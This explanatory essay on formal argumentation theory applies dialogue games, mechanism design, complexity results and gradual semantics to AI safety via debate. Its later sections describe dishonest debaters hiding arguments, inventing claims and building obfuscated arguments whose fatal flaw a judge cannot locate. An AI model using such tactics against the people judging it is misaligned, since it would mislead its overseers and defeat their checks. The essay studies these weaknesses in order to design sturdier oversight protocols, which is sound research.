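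Stable extensions need a different added rule, because a game confined to the attacks on r would never reach a self-attacking statement elsewhere in the graph. Caminada and Wu let the opponent question the proponent about any argument that neither side has mentioned.

### When one line is enough

In the credulous game, the proponent proves that an argument is in a preferred extension by winning one discussion. The opponent may return to any earlier move and loses only after raising every attack on everything the proponent has said, so a discussion won by the proponent contains a complete defence. Caminada thinks this is closer to ordinary persuasion, where people expect to convince each other in one conversation.

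He also describes a grounded game with the same property. The proponent claims that an argument has to be the case. The opponent can reply that an attacker can be the case, or at least that nobody has ruled it out. The opponent must concede the proponent's argument after retracting all its attackers, and must retract an attacker after conceding an argument against that attacker. To prevent loops, the opponent wins if any argument comes up twice as a claim or an objection.

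If the players discuss r in the bridge graph without e, the opponent raises a, the proponent answers with c, and the opponent concedes c and retracts a. The same happens with b and d, after which the opponent has to concede r. If e is in the graph, the opponent raises it against d and the proponent cannot answer. Starting with the weaker objection now delays the opponent but doesn't make it lose.

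Such a discussion can also expose contradictions between parts of a defence. Suppose the only answer to the ambulance objection is "staff will open the barrier day and night", and the only answer to a new objection about cost is "the barrier will need no staff". Each answer attacks the other, so no consistent position can use both. Modgil and Caminada also describe a credulous game in which the opponent answers only the proponent's last move and can't repeat itself. In that game, the proponent can win the disputes about ambulances and cost separately, so their theorem requires an extra check that none of the proponent's arguments across all the disputes attack each other. In the Vreeswijk and Prakken game, both answers would appear in the same discussion, and the opponent could use one to attack the other. The Standard Grounded Game needs no extra check, because only the opponent can repeat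 itself.

### Building arguments during play

All these games start from a finished graph, but people in a real debate usually produce their arguments as they go. *A General Framework for Sound Assumption-based Argumentation Dialogues* (Fan and Toni, 2014) models a conversation in which two agents build the graph together. It uses assumption-based argumentation, in which an argument is a deduction from rules and assumptions. One argument attacks another by establishing the contrary of one of its assumptions.

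On each turn, an agent can state a claim, a rule, an assumption or a contrary, or it can pass. In the bridge dispute, one agent might state the rule that a closure delays ambulances if it shuts out emergency vehicles, then assume that the closure does shut them out. The other might state that emergency access is the contrary of that assumption and give a rule from which emergency access follows. These statements form the arguments b and d and the attack from d to b.

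A legal-move function determines what an agent may say next. An outcome function checks whether the finished dialogue has certain properties, such as leaving no attack unanswered. Fan and Toni prove that, with suitable choices of both functions, a successful dialogue yields a dispute tree for the claim, so the claim is acceptable under grounded, admissible or ideal semantics.

This guarantee covers only acceptability in the framework that pools the agents' statements, and Fan and Toni allow an agent to make up rules that it doesn't hold. An agent could invent a rule that every closed bridge gives ambulances access, and the dialogue could still succeed if the other agent didn't challenge it. The results also cover only soundness, so they don't guarantee that two agents who between them know a good defence of a claim will produce it.

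### Where AI debate differs

In AI debate, each debater may defend their own answer. Each is then the proponent of one answer and the opponent of the other, so a single debate mixes two games. Some of the rules of these games closely resemble those of debate. A proponent can't replace the argument at the root, just as a debater can't switch answers. One unanswered attack defeats a proponent, and one refuted point can defeat a debater.

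The rule for legal moves carries over less well to free-text debate. In the formal game, a move is legal if the graph contains an arrow from it to the argument it answers, which a program can check. Free-text debates have no list of arrows, so the judge has to decide whether a statement answers the point before it. In the formal game, whoever drew the graph already made that judgment.

The formal game and AI debate also end for different reasons. On a finite graph, the restrictions on repetition guarantee that the formal game ends, and a player loses when they have no legal move left in the graph. In AI debate, a debater can always write another sentence, so the debate ends at a turn limit or when the debaters expect further statements to make no difference. If a debater says nothing more, the judge can't tell whether no good reply exists or the debater failed to find one.

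A referee for the dispute r, b, d, e only has to check three arrows and confirm that nothing in the graph attacks e, which requires no opinion about barriers or ambulances. But a judge in an AI debate who reads the same four statements has to decide whether the barrier opens too slowly and whether that matters.

The judge also sees only one line of play. On a fixed graph, that line is enough to determine the outcome if both debaters choose their best moves. The proponent has a winning reply to every attack when r is in the grounded extension, and otherwise the opponent can choose attacks that win against every reply. But if the opponent opens with a in the original bridge graph, the judge reads r, a, c and wrongly closes the bridge, even though every statement in the transcript may be true. The judge can make the opposite mistake in the graph without e, if the proponent overlooks d and leaves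 the ambulance objection unanswered.

Reading a whole strategy would remove this dependence on good choices, but it would take far longer. If each proponent argument faces three attacks and every dispute ends after five exchanges, a complete strategy contains 3⁵ = 243 disputes. A debate transcript shows only one of these, which is eleven statements long. AI debate relies on training to produce an opponent that finds the right dispute, whereas the formal proof covers all 243.

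A single line also can't reveal a contradiction that spans two branches. In the barrier example, a debater could respond to a point about ambulances by promising constant staff, and to a point about cost by promising no staff. Each transcript would look consistent on its own.

Letting the losing side go back would prevent some of these failures, with a moderate increase in the length of the transcript. An opponent who lost the line r, a, c could return to r with b, and the transcript would grow from three statements to six. The opponent would still have to know about the slow barrier and convince the judge of it.

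## Debaters who choose which arguments to reveal

An acceptability semantics applies to whatever graph it is given, but in a real debate the graph contains only the arguments that debaters choose to reveal. Suppose only the supporters of closing the bridge know that the barrier opens too slowly (e). The proposal (r) fails if they mention this and wins if they don't. The council follows the labelling rules in both cases, but in the second it labels a graph that is missing e.

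Economists call the study of such problems mechanism design. They look for rules under which self-interested people, each with private information, produce the outcome the designer wants.

### When hiding an argument pays

Rahwan and Larson (2008), in *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation*, treat the grounded semantics as a mechanism. Each agent has a private set of arguments, and all agents simultaneously reveal any subset of their own. The mechanism pools the revealed arguments and computes the grounded extension, with the attacks between arguments fixed. The goal is to reach the verdict a judge would reach if she knew every argument. The mechanism is strategy-proof if each agent does at least as well by revealing everything as by revealing less, whatever the others reveal.

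Rahwan and Larson assume that each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, like a politician who loses face when a claim is rejected. In the bridge graph, suppose the opponents hold the objections about trade (a) and ambulances (b), and the supporters hold r, e and the replies to those objections (c and d). If both sides reveal all their arguments, the grounded extension is {b, c, e}, which contains two of the supporters' arguments. If the supporters hide e, it is {c, d, r}, which contains three. The supporters therefore do better by hiding an argument, so the mechanism is not strategy-proof.

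They prove that an agent never gains by hiding arguments if no agent's set contains an argument that directly or indirectly attacks another in the same set. An indirect attack is a path with an odd number of arrows, such as e → d → b → r. The proof works because a new argument can remove an old one from the grounded extension only if such a path runs from the new one to the old one. If no such path connects two arguments in its own set, an agent that reveals one more argument cannot lose any it had already won. The path may run through other agents' arguments, so a set can look consistent until another agent reveals the arguments in the middle.

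Rahwan and Larson also state that the condition is necessary, but they argue from a single example, and the claim is false for some graphs. Suppose the ambulance service holds d, so the supporters hold only r, c and e. Argument e still indirectly attacks r. But if the supporters hide e, they now gain r and lose e, so they have two accepted arguments either way.

Most campaigners would care about r, not the tally. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé model this kind of preference in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics* by giving each agent one "focal" argument that it wants accepted. If r is the supporters' focal argument, they gain by hiding e even when the ambulance service holds d. An agent can't gain by hiding arguments if none of its arguments directly or indirectly attacks its focal argument. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example,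 if the supporters could also say that a new ambulance station will open across the river, and nobody could dispute it, that would answer b and they would have no reason to hide e. Pan, Larson and Rahwan study the same question for preferred extensions in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics*.

A judge can rarely check these conditions, because doing so requires knowing the arguments that the agents might be hiding. An opponent who knows the same things is a more practical protection. If the opponents also know about the slow barrier, they will mention it, and the supporters gain nothing by staying silent. Debates between copies of one model largely have this protection, though it weakens if one copy has documents that the other lacks.

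Debaters who take turns can also hold arguments back until they need them. Guido Governatori, Michael Maher and Francesco Olivieri define such games in the Journal of Applied Logics' *Special Issue on Formal Argumentation* (2021). The players add private arguments to a shared graph without knowing which arguments the other still holds. On each turn, a player must change the verdict or lose. In the symmetric version, the opponent has to establish the contrary of the disputed claim, while in the asymmetric version, the opponent only has to prevent the claim from being accepted. In an asymmetric game about the bridge, the opponents might play b and the supporters d. If only the supporters know about e, they win without lying. Choosing a good move can be computationally hard.

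In Dickson, Hafer and Landa's model in *Rules of Debate*, speakers are less inclined to argue when listeners can learn a lot from an argument that fails to convince them.

### Five facts and time for two

A judge who has time for only part of the evidence can make mistakes even if both sides know everything and neither can lie. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, study a listener who must choose between two outcomes. Each of five independent facts favours one outcome, and the correct outcome is the one that most of them favour. Both debaters know all five facts, but each can cite only those in its own favour. If the listener had time for three facts, it could ask one debater to produce three and never be wrong. Glazer and Rubinstein allow only two, and count the mistakes the listener makes under the best rule across the 32 possible combinations.

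| Procedure | Fewest mistakes |
|---|---|
| One debater cites two facts | 4 |
| Each debater cites one fact, simultaneously | 5 |
| One debater cites a fact, then the other replies with one | 3 |

If a lone speaker could win by citing any two favourable facts, the listener would make ten mistakes, one for every combination in which exactly two facts favour the speaker. The best rule for one speaker divides the facts into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and requires both cited facts to come from the same group. A speaker with three favourable facts always has such a pair, but only four of the ten two-fact combinations provide one.

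The best rule for a fact and a reply is stranger:

| First debater cites | Second debater wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

The first debater wrongly wins when they have only facts 1 and 2 or only facts 3 and 4, and wrongly loses when they have exactly facts 1, 3 and 5. The right side wins in every other case.

Fact 3 is as good evidence as fact 2, but it does not answer fact 1, because citing it reveals that fact 2 favours the first debater. A second debater who had fact 2 would have cited it instead. The listener then knows that the first debater has facts 1 and 2, and in the equilibrium that Glazer and Rubinstein describe, the first debater is right with probability 3/4.

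The order of speaking also matters. Neither fact 1 nor fact 3 answers the other, so whichever is raised first wins. Preventing this for every pair of facts would take at least ten winning replies, one for each of the ten possible pairs. The table has eight, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no optimal rule has more.

This makes the debate awkward to draw as an argument graph. Fact 2 defeats fact 1 because the listener announced that it would, and nothing in either fact's content would lead a person to draw an arrow from fact 2 to fact 1. A graph that records only how claims bear on each other omits what a judge can infer from a debater's choice of reply.

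People do seem to treat equally strong replies unequally. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 38 students which of four cities best answers evidence that education has deteriorated in Bangkok, in a debate about capitals worldwide. Half chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. In another question, an opponent cites Tuesday's schedule to show that one television channel is better, and 69% of 58 students preferred to reply with Wednesday's schedule over Thursday's. The samples were small, and Glazer and Rubinstein call for more research. They suggest that the preference may reflect a sensible debate rule rather than a fallacy. Their own numbers give this only limited support, because a rule that Far Eastern cities must be answered with Far Eastern cities, and other cities with cities outside the region, makes seven mistakes, while a rule that lets one speaker cite two cities from the same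 group makes only four.

Accuracy improves much more if debaters may make claims that could be false. In one such procedure, the first debater names three facts as favourable, and the second wins only by proving that one of them is not. A first debater with three favourable facts can safely name them, while one with fewer must include a false claim. The procedure always gives the correct result and requires proof of at most one fact. It has the same structure as the prime-counting debate.

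### Rewarding the side with more arguments

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) generalises the problem and connects it to AI safety via debate. The judge, called the principal, knows the possible scenarios, the probability of each, and which actions each debater could take in each scenario. An action might be a single argument, a bundle of arguments, or a complete plan for a debate with several rounds. The principal publicly commits to a policy that sets each side's chance of winning for every pair of actions. The debaters then act simultaneously, each trying to win.

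The principal wants to minimise error. In the cases where the two debaters look alike in advance, error is the probability that the wrong one wins:

error = E[½ · P(agent 1 wins when 2 should) + ½ · P(agent 2 wins when 1 should)]

The expectation is taken over the scenarios. In the common-knowledge version, each debater can see which actions the other has. In the private-information version, each debater sees only its own actions, but knows whether it should win. This second version is a Bayesian game, in which players choose their best action given their beliefs about what they cannot see.

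In their running example, a politician wants to know whether minimum-wage increases have tended to accompany higher or lower productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one economist's answer and 8 support the other's, but the politician has time to check only four examples from each. Both economists can easily supply four. The politician can still learn something by announcing an arbitrary preference, such as for examples from countries with seven-letter names, because the economist with more examples is more likely to have some that qualify.

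With private information, the principal can rank all the debaters' possible actions at random and let the debater who plays the higher-ranked action win. If the right side has W possible actions and the wrong side has L, the wrong side holds the top-ranked action with probability L/(W + L). When each economist gives one example, this is 8/40, or 20%. If they must each give four, the right side has 35,960 possible sets and the wrong side has 70, so the error falls to about 0.2%.

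Common knowledge allows a better policy. The principal "highlights" a few actions at random, lets highlighted actions beat all others, and picks a random winner for each pair of highlighted actions. Suppose the wrong side has one highlighted action and the right side has a hundred. Each of the hundred has an even chance of beating that one action, so the probability that none does is 2⁻¹⁰⁰. The right side can see which action it has to beat and picks one that beats it. For the economists, Heckett and Conitzer calculate an accuracy of at least 99.99%.

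Under common knowledge, the error bound falls faster than the reciprocal of any polynomial in W/L as that ratio grows. Private information rules out such a general guarantee, because for any W ≥ L, every policy has an error of at least L/(2W) in some games. Extra arguments can hurt the right side. Suppose the wrong side holds one move from rock-paper-scissors and the right side holds only the move that beats it. A policy that follows the usual rules makes no errors. If the right side instead has all three moves, it can no longer infer the opponent's move from its own options, and the error is at least 1/6.

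An algorithm can compute the error of a given policy in time polynomial in the size of the game's description, but finding the best policy is hard because even deciding whether any policy has zero error is NP-complete in all the versions they study. The proof encodes the problem of choosing true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. In some scenarios the first debater should win and can name only a value for one variable. In others the second should win and can name only a variable from one clause. A policy with zero error would have to pick a winning value for each variable and, for each clause, a variable whose value satisfies it.

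The description can also be enormous. The politician's policy is a table with about 65 million rows and 65 million columns, so nobody could carry out the procedure as written, though the 99.99% figure shows what is possible in principle.

### Arguments that debaters can invent

These results assume that debaters cannot fake arguments. Rahwan and Larson assume an external verifier who expels any agent caught making up an argument. The politician checks all eight examples, and an economist whose example is false loses immediately. A language model, however, can write a new argument whenever it needs one.

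How much this matters depends on what the judge can check. If debaters can quote from a text, as the human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* could, a program can confirm each quotation, and the set of possible quotations is fixed. The assumptions then hold fairly well for the quotations, but not for what the debaters say about them, and a genuine quotation can still be irrelevant.

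Without such checks, opponents with no evidence about the barrier can assert that it opens too slowly, and r falls unless someone answers. Rahwan and colleagues show that honesty remains safe if, in addition to the condition on hiding, no argument outside an agent's set would directly or indirectly defend its focal argument. This second condition fails here because e defends the ambulance objection, and it will fail in most debates between models that can write any sentence they like.

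Rules that reward the side with more arguments are especially vulnerable to invented ones. Suppose the right side has 10,000 genuine arguments and the wrong side has 100, which gives the ranking rule an error of about 1%. If each side can invent another 10,000 that pass inspection, the error rises to about 34%, and the rule mostly measures how easily each side produces plausible text. The principal would also need to know in advance which arguments might be available and how likely each scenario is, which nobody can list for an open-ended debate. Heckett and Conitzer leave open how to represent very large games compactly.

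In AI debate, the opponent is responsible for catching invented claims, so the verifier does not have to catch them all. Glazer and Rubinstein's procedure with three claimed facts shows how this can work even when debaters are free to lie. But the second debater in that procedure knows which claim is false and can prove it in one step. An AI debater cannot do this against an obfuscated argument, because neither side can locate the flaw.

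## What it costs to compute or check a verdict

Determining the winner from an argument graph takes computing time, and a judge also needs time to check the claims in it. Argumentation theorists have mostly studied the computing time, which depends on the semantics and the shape of the graph.

### The complexity of each rule

The table shows how hard it is to decide credulous acceptance (in at least one extension) and sceptical acceptance (in all of them).

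| Semantics | Credulous acceptance | Sceptical acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | P-complete |
| Complete | NP-complete | P-complete |
| Preferred | NP-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete |
| Stable | NP-complete | coNP-complete |

*Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* (2011) lists the classes for the last three rules, and *On the Intertranslatability of Argumentation Semantics* (2014) covers the grounded one. The classes mean the following:

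- P: a program can find the answer in polynomial time.
- NP: every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- coNP: every "no" has such a proof.
- Π₂ᵖ: every "no" has a short counterexample, but checking the counterexample can be as hard as any problem in coNP.
- Complete: the problem is among the hardest in its class. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for the NP-, coNP- or Π₂ᵖ-complete problems, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

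Sceptical acceptance is harder to decide under preferred semantics than under stable semantics because counterexamples are harder to check. A counterexample is an extension that leaves the argument out. A program can confirm that a set is stable by going through the attacks once, but confirming that a set is preferred means ruling out every larger admissible set, which is coNP-complete according to *Design and Results of the Second International Competition on Computational Models* (2019). The same article notes that if a graph has no stable extension, every argument in it counts as sceptically accepted under stable semantics. One irrelevant self-attacking statement can therefore make both sides of a debate win.

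The NP-complete entries come from standoffs, in which two arguments attack each other. Suppose the bridge plan leaves 30 choices open, such as whether to staff the barrier or automate it. The two options for each choice attack each other, and each option answers some of the objections to the proposal, r. Then r belongs to a preferred extension exactly when some combination of options answers every objection, and there are 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations. *Diversity of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation* (Fichte, Hecher and colleagues, 2026) gives the general construction, which turns a logical formula into a graph whose top argument is credulously accepted exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true.

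Graphs without cycles have no standoffs, so all four rules are easy to compute on them. The easy cases in *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation* also include graphs with no even-length cycles, which have only one preferred extension, and symmetric graphs, in which every attack is mutual. In a symmetric graph, any argument that doesn't attack itself can defend itself, so it is credulously accepted. This makes credulous acceptance trivial to compute but useless for choosing a winner.

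Verdicts are also easy to compute on graphs that are nearly trees. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree. A tree has treewidth 1, and a square grid with k nodes on each side has treewidth k. If the treewidth has a fixed bound, an algorithm can process the graph piece by piece in time proportional to the graph's size, although the time for each piece rises steeply with the bound.

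### What solvers manage

In practice, programs often do much better than the worst case. The International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation (ICCMA) has tested them every two years since 2015. The graphs in the 2023 round had between 100 and 2.5 million arguments, with an average of about 30,000 (Järvisalo, Lehtonen and Niskanen, *ICCMA 2023*). Each graph in the 2025 round had at least 100 arguments (Apostolakis, Popescu and Wallner, *Sixth International Competition on Computational Models of Argumentation*).

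| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 329 | 322 |
| Time limit per graph | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Memory limit | 16 GB | 32 GB |
| Credulous preferred acceptance, solved by the winner | 312 (95%) | at least 96% |
| Sceptical preferred acceptance, solved by the winner | 299 (91%) | at least 94% |

The 2025 percentages are lower bounds calculated from the average scores in ICCMA's *Results and Data*, where each failure counts as 2,400 seconds. The two rounds used different sets of graphs and different memory limits, so the table doesn't show how much the solvers improved.

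Size alone did not make a graph hard to solve. In 2023, at least one solver handled every graph from one generator under the complete, preferred and stable rules, including graphs with tens of thousands of arguments. Under two more demanding rules, there were graphs with 301 to 1,489 arguments that no solver handled.

The program harper++ uses a shortcut. It treats an argument as sceptically accepted under the preferred rule only if the argument is in the grounded extension. In 2023 it was correct on 300 of the 303 graphs that exact solvers had settled. The correct answer was "no" for 271 of those graphs, so a program that always answered "no" would also have scored well. Most of the graphs came from random generators or translations of other computing problems, and human debates may be easier or harder.

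Structured frameworks, which build arguments from rules and assumptions, can require more computation. Järvisalo and colleagues report the same complexity classes for the competition's form of assumption-based argumentation as for abstract graphs, but a short list of rules can produce a very large graph. Suppose a claim follows from ten subclaims, and two rules support each subclaim. Those 21 rules yield 2¹⁰ = 1,024 arguments for the claim. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (2025) allowed ten minutes for each of 1,440 randomly generated frameworks, and the program ran out of time on 92 of them while still building the arguments. The frameworks that timed out had a median of only 60 sentences.

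A solver can avoid this by working directly with sets of assumptions. ASPforABA works this way and solved 381 of 400 credulous problems in 2023. AcbAr, which first translates the rules into an abstract graph, solved 221. The programs differ in other ways, so the translation may not explain the whole gap. ASTRA, which relies on low treewidth, solved three, probably because randomly generated frameworks are rarely close to trees.

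### Counting nodes

On a finite debate tree, the grounded rule gives the same answer as the other rules, so computing a verdict doesn't fall into the hard complexity classes. To label the tree, a program tracks how many of each argument's attackers are not yet out. An argument whose count is zero is in, and everything it attacks is out. Each time an argument goes out, the program subtracts one from the count of each argument it attacks. The program follows each arrow at most once, and a tree has one fewer arrow than nodes, so the running time is linear in the number of nodes.

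Linear time is possible only because a turn limit keeps the tree finite. *Complexity of Grounded Semantics and Preferred Semantics in Finitary Argumentation Frameworks* (2026) considers infinite graphs in which each argument has a finite list of attackers that a program can produce. On these graphs, a program can eventually confirm that any argument in the grounded extension belongs to it, but no program can confirm that every argument outside the extension is outside.

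The real burden is the number of nodes. If every claim has four replies and the tree is six levels deep below the root, it contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 + 4,096 = 5,461 nodes. One path from the root to a leaf contains seven. A winning strategy for the side defending the root, which needs only one reply to each attack, falls in between:

| Depth | Whole tree | Winning strategy | One path |
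|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 5,461 | 169 | 7 |
| 10 | 1,398,101 | 2,729 | 11 |

A computer can label any of these trees almost instantly, but somebody still has to check the leaves and the attacks. At one minute per node, a person would need 91 hours to check the tree of depth six, almost three hours for a winning strategy and seven minutes for one path. Reading the winning strategy is enough only if the judge can trust that it includes every attack the other side could make.

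### How debate avoids reading the tree

In Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result, the judge needs to check only one path through the debate tree. The proof uses the same halving method as their prime-counting example. A computation with a polynomial amount of memory can run for exponentially many steps, say 2¹⁰⁰. Alice states the result and what the memory contains at the halfway point, and Bob picks a half that contains an error. They repeat this on the chosen half, and after 100 rounds the judge has one step to check.

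Optimal play is a very strong assumption here. Alice has to know the memory's contents halfway through a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which no physical computer could run, and Bob has to know which half is wrong. The judge must also be right about the last step.

The judge in this result still reads the whole transcript. *Debate is efficient with your time* examines how little the judge needs to read, counting each bit read from the question or transcript as one query. Its main method is cross-examination. Suppose a circuit of m logic gates computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ m queries, then the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of log₂ m + 3.

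The same method would work on a debate tree. Alice would label all 5,461 nodes "in" or "out", and Bob would name one node whose label is wrong. The judge would read that node's 13-bit address, its label and the labels of its four replies. If Bob named a leaf, the judge would have to decide whether its claim is true.

The paper applies cross-examination to the judge's own computation to prove that a number of queries proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for every problem in PSPACE/poly. (PSPACE/poly is PSPACE plus a polynomial amount of extra information that depends only on the input's length.) If the answer can depend on every bit of an n-bit input, the judge needs at least log₂ n queries. Choosing queries at random and accepting an error rate of up to a third saves at most three queries.

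The paper estimates that a million-bit input takes around 20 queries, which is close to the minimum. The guarantee is weaker for problems that need larger circuits, but even a circuit with a trillion gates would take at most 43 queries. The theorem assumes that the judge follows a fixed procedure and that the debaters know this procedure and have unlimited computing power. The paper leaves open what happens when the debaters have limited power, when a language model is the judge, or when queries are about human values. Reading one bit also takes much less work than deciding whether a barrier opens too slowly.

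*Scalable AI safety via doubly-efficient debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. Its honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent who uses exponentially many. But the protocol covers fewer problems, and the debaters must write out a complete argument that a human could check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how much writing this requires with the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a program. The system would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original recursive debate, it would only have to explain the parts that the other debater challenged.

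### Obfuscated arguments

Limited debaters may also fail to find the path that matters. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, ran debates on physics questions with human debaters and judges. To stop dishonest debaters from evading questions, they made each side state separate claims, raise objections and continue with one disputed claim. This reduced evasion, but a dishonest debater could still build a large argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

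A dishonest debater can do this by choosing a subclaim that is probably true if the dishonest answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong. The subclaim must sound reasonable and give useful support to the answer. The debater then supports it with another subclaim chosen the same way, and repeats this until the argument is large. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false without knowing which step to reject.

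Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example with RSA-2048, a huge number whose prime factors nobody has found. The honest debater runs a reliable test to show that the number isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that no prime factor is smaller than some number X and that none is larger. At least one of these claims must be false, but knowing which one would help to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the proof behind the test contains an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular example to fool a judge, because the two arguments look so different, but they found the physics arguments much harder to tell apart.

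Suppose one of the 4,096 leaves in the tree of depth six is false and the conclusion depends on all of them. A randomly chosen path reaches the false leaf with probability 1/4,096, or about 0.02%. A judge who checks 100 leaves at random misses it about 98% of the time. The judge would also find nothing wrong if the argument were sound, so a clean check of 100 leaves is only weak evidence that it is.

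No labelling rule can separate a flawed argument from a sound one when nobody can say which leaf of the flawed argument is false. Nobody can attack that leaf, so the two arguments have the same graph and receive the same verdict. The honest debater could attack the whole argument with "there is an error somewhere", but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument, so a rule that accepted this objection would reject both arguments.

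Checking every leaf would work but save no effort. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can be trusted only when an argument is small enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold despite a few. Cross-examination had let debaters with unlimited computation settle problems in NEXP, a class far larger than NP. If debaters are limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano expect to trust only conclusions in MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can make random choices.

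### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing which debater has to locate an error. Their protocol works as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. Alice chooses one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim until they reach something the judge can check.

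In the original debate, Bob has to find the false leaf. Here he can give low probabilities to many subclaims, and Alice has to show that a particular probability is wrong. If neither can find the flaw, Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob does not need much more computation than Alice to produce probabilities that she cannot distinguish from the truth.

This makes it harder for an honest prover to win. Suppose Alice's conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims, all of them true, and Bob gives each one a probability of 99%. Each number is almost right, so Alice gains very little by correcting any of them. Together they give the conclusion a probability of only 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition, which says that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims must not have a large effect on the truth of the main claim. An argument that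 needs only 60 of 100 independent tests to succeed would almost certainly hold under Bob's estimates.

An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one subclaim given others), which caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Under this definition, an honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable subproblems can always win. If the argument is unstable, the protocol can reject a true answer, but an honest estimator still wins on average against a dishonest prover.

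The theorem covers questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that human judgments can verify. It assumes those judgments are accurate. It also constructs Bob's strategy only after fixing Alice's, whereas in training both debaters would change at once.

It is unclear how many useful arguments are stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural condition, since people should distrust a conclusion that depends on the exact combination of many imprecise judgments. But some of the honest arguments in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates were fragile. Two of them had reached about 30 nodes with less than half the tree written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a leaf to favour the honest side. To win under the new protocol, an honest debater with such an argument might have to find another argument for the same answer, with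 enough independent evidence that a few mistakes would not change the conclusion.

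## Giving arguments degrees of strength

Under Dung's rules, an argument doesn't count for more when it has enough independent evidence to survive a few mistakes. A ten-second delay at the bridge's barrier counts the same as a ten-minute one, and reasons in favour of the closure, such as quieter streets, don't count at all. Gradual semantics instead gives each argument a number for its strength. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea behind one such rule as "a weak rebuttal should count less than a strong one".

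### Base strengths

The usual starting point is a quantitative bipolar framework, written ⟨A, R, S, τ⟩. A is the set of arguments, R contains the attacks, S contains the supports, and τ gives each argument a base strength between 0 and 1. A gradual semantics turns the base strengths into final strengths, usually in two steps. The first step combines the strengths of an argument's attackers and supporters into one number, and the second uses that number to raise or lower the argument's base strength. *Modular Semantics and Characteristics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation Graphs* (Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) calls these steps aggregation and influence. An argument with no attackers or supporters keeps its base strength.

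According to *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* (2025), the base strength represents how trustworthy an argument is or how certain its premises are. On a discussion site, it might come from readers' votes. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Potyka, 2018) suggests using an expert's track record, with some imaginary past cases added so that a short record doesn't count for too much. If an expert was right five times and wrong twice, the record alone would give a base strength of 0.71. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure lowers this to 0.67, and adding ten of each instead lowers it to 0.56.

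If the debaters in an AI debate supply these numbers, each has a reason to overstate the strength of its own arguments, so Irving and colleagues suggested letting the opponent attack overstated confidence. If the judge supplies them, the judge must first assess each argument separately, and the formula only combines those assessments.

### Three formulas

The h-categoriser, which Philippe Besnard and Anthony Hunter proposed in 2001, uses only attacks. *A Comparative Study of Ranking-based Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2016) gives the formula:

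Cat(x) = 1 / (1 + the sum of Cat(y) over every y that attacks x)

An argument with no attackers gets a strength of 1. The table shows the strengths for the bridge example in the full graph, without the slow barrier, and with the manufacturer's test (f) added. Arguments e and f attack each other.

| Argument | Full graph | Without e | With f added |
|---|---|---|---|
| c: no trade lost elsewhere | 1 | 1 | 1 |
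| e: slow barrier | 1 | – | 0.62 |
| f: manufacturer's test | – | – | 0.62 |
| d: emergency access | 0.50 | 1 | 0.62 |
| a: lost trade | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| b: delayed ambulances | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| r: close the bridge | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.47 |

Removing e changes r from rejected to accepted under Dung's rules, but here it raises r's strength only from 0.46 to 0.50. Without e, the proposal and both objections have the same strength, even though the grounded rule accepts the proposal and rejects the objections. *Extension-ranking Semantics for Abstract Argumentation* (2025) likewise warns that the h-categoriser does not necessarily reflect Dung's notion of acceptance very well.

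A weighted version replaces the 1 at the top of the fraction with the argument's base strength. If a ten-second delay gives e a base strength of 0.1 and every other argument has 1, then r has a strength of 0.49, so the minor objection has little effect. A related rule, the weighted max-based semantics, counts only the strongest attacker and gives r a strength of 0.60 in the full graph.

DF-QuAD, which Antonio Rago and colleagues published in 2016, also counts supports. Writing σ for final strength, it first calculates

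g = ∏(1 − σ(y)) over the attackers − ∏(1 − σ(z)) over the supporters

where a product with no terms equals 1. It then moves the base strength down or up:

- σ(x) = τ(x) · (1 + g) if g is negative or zero
- σ(x) = τ(x) + (1 − τ(x)) · g if g is positive

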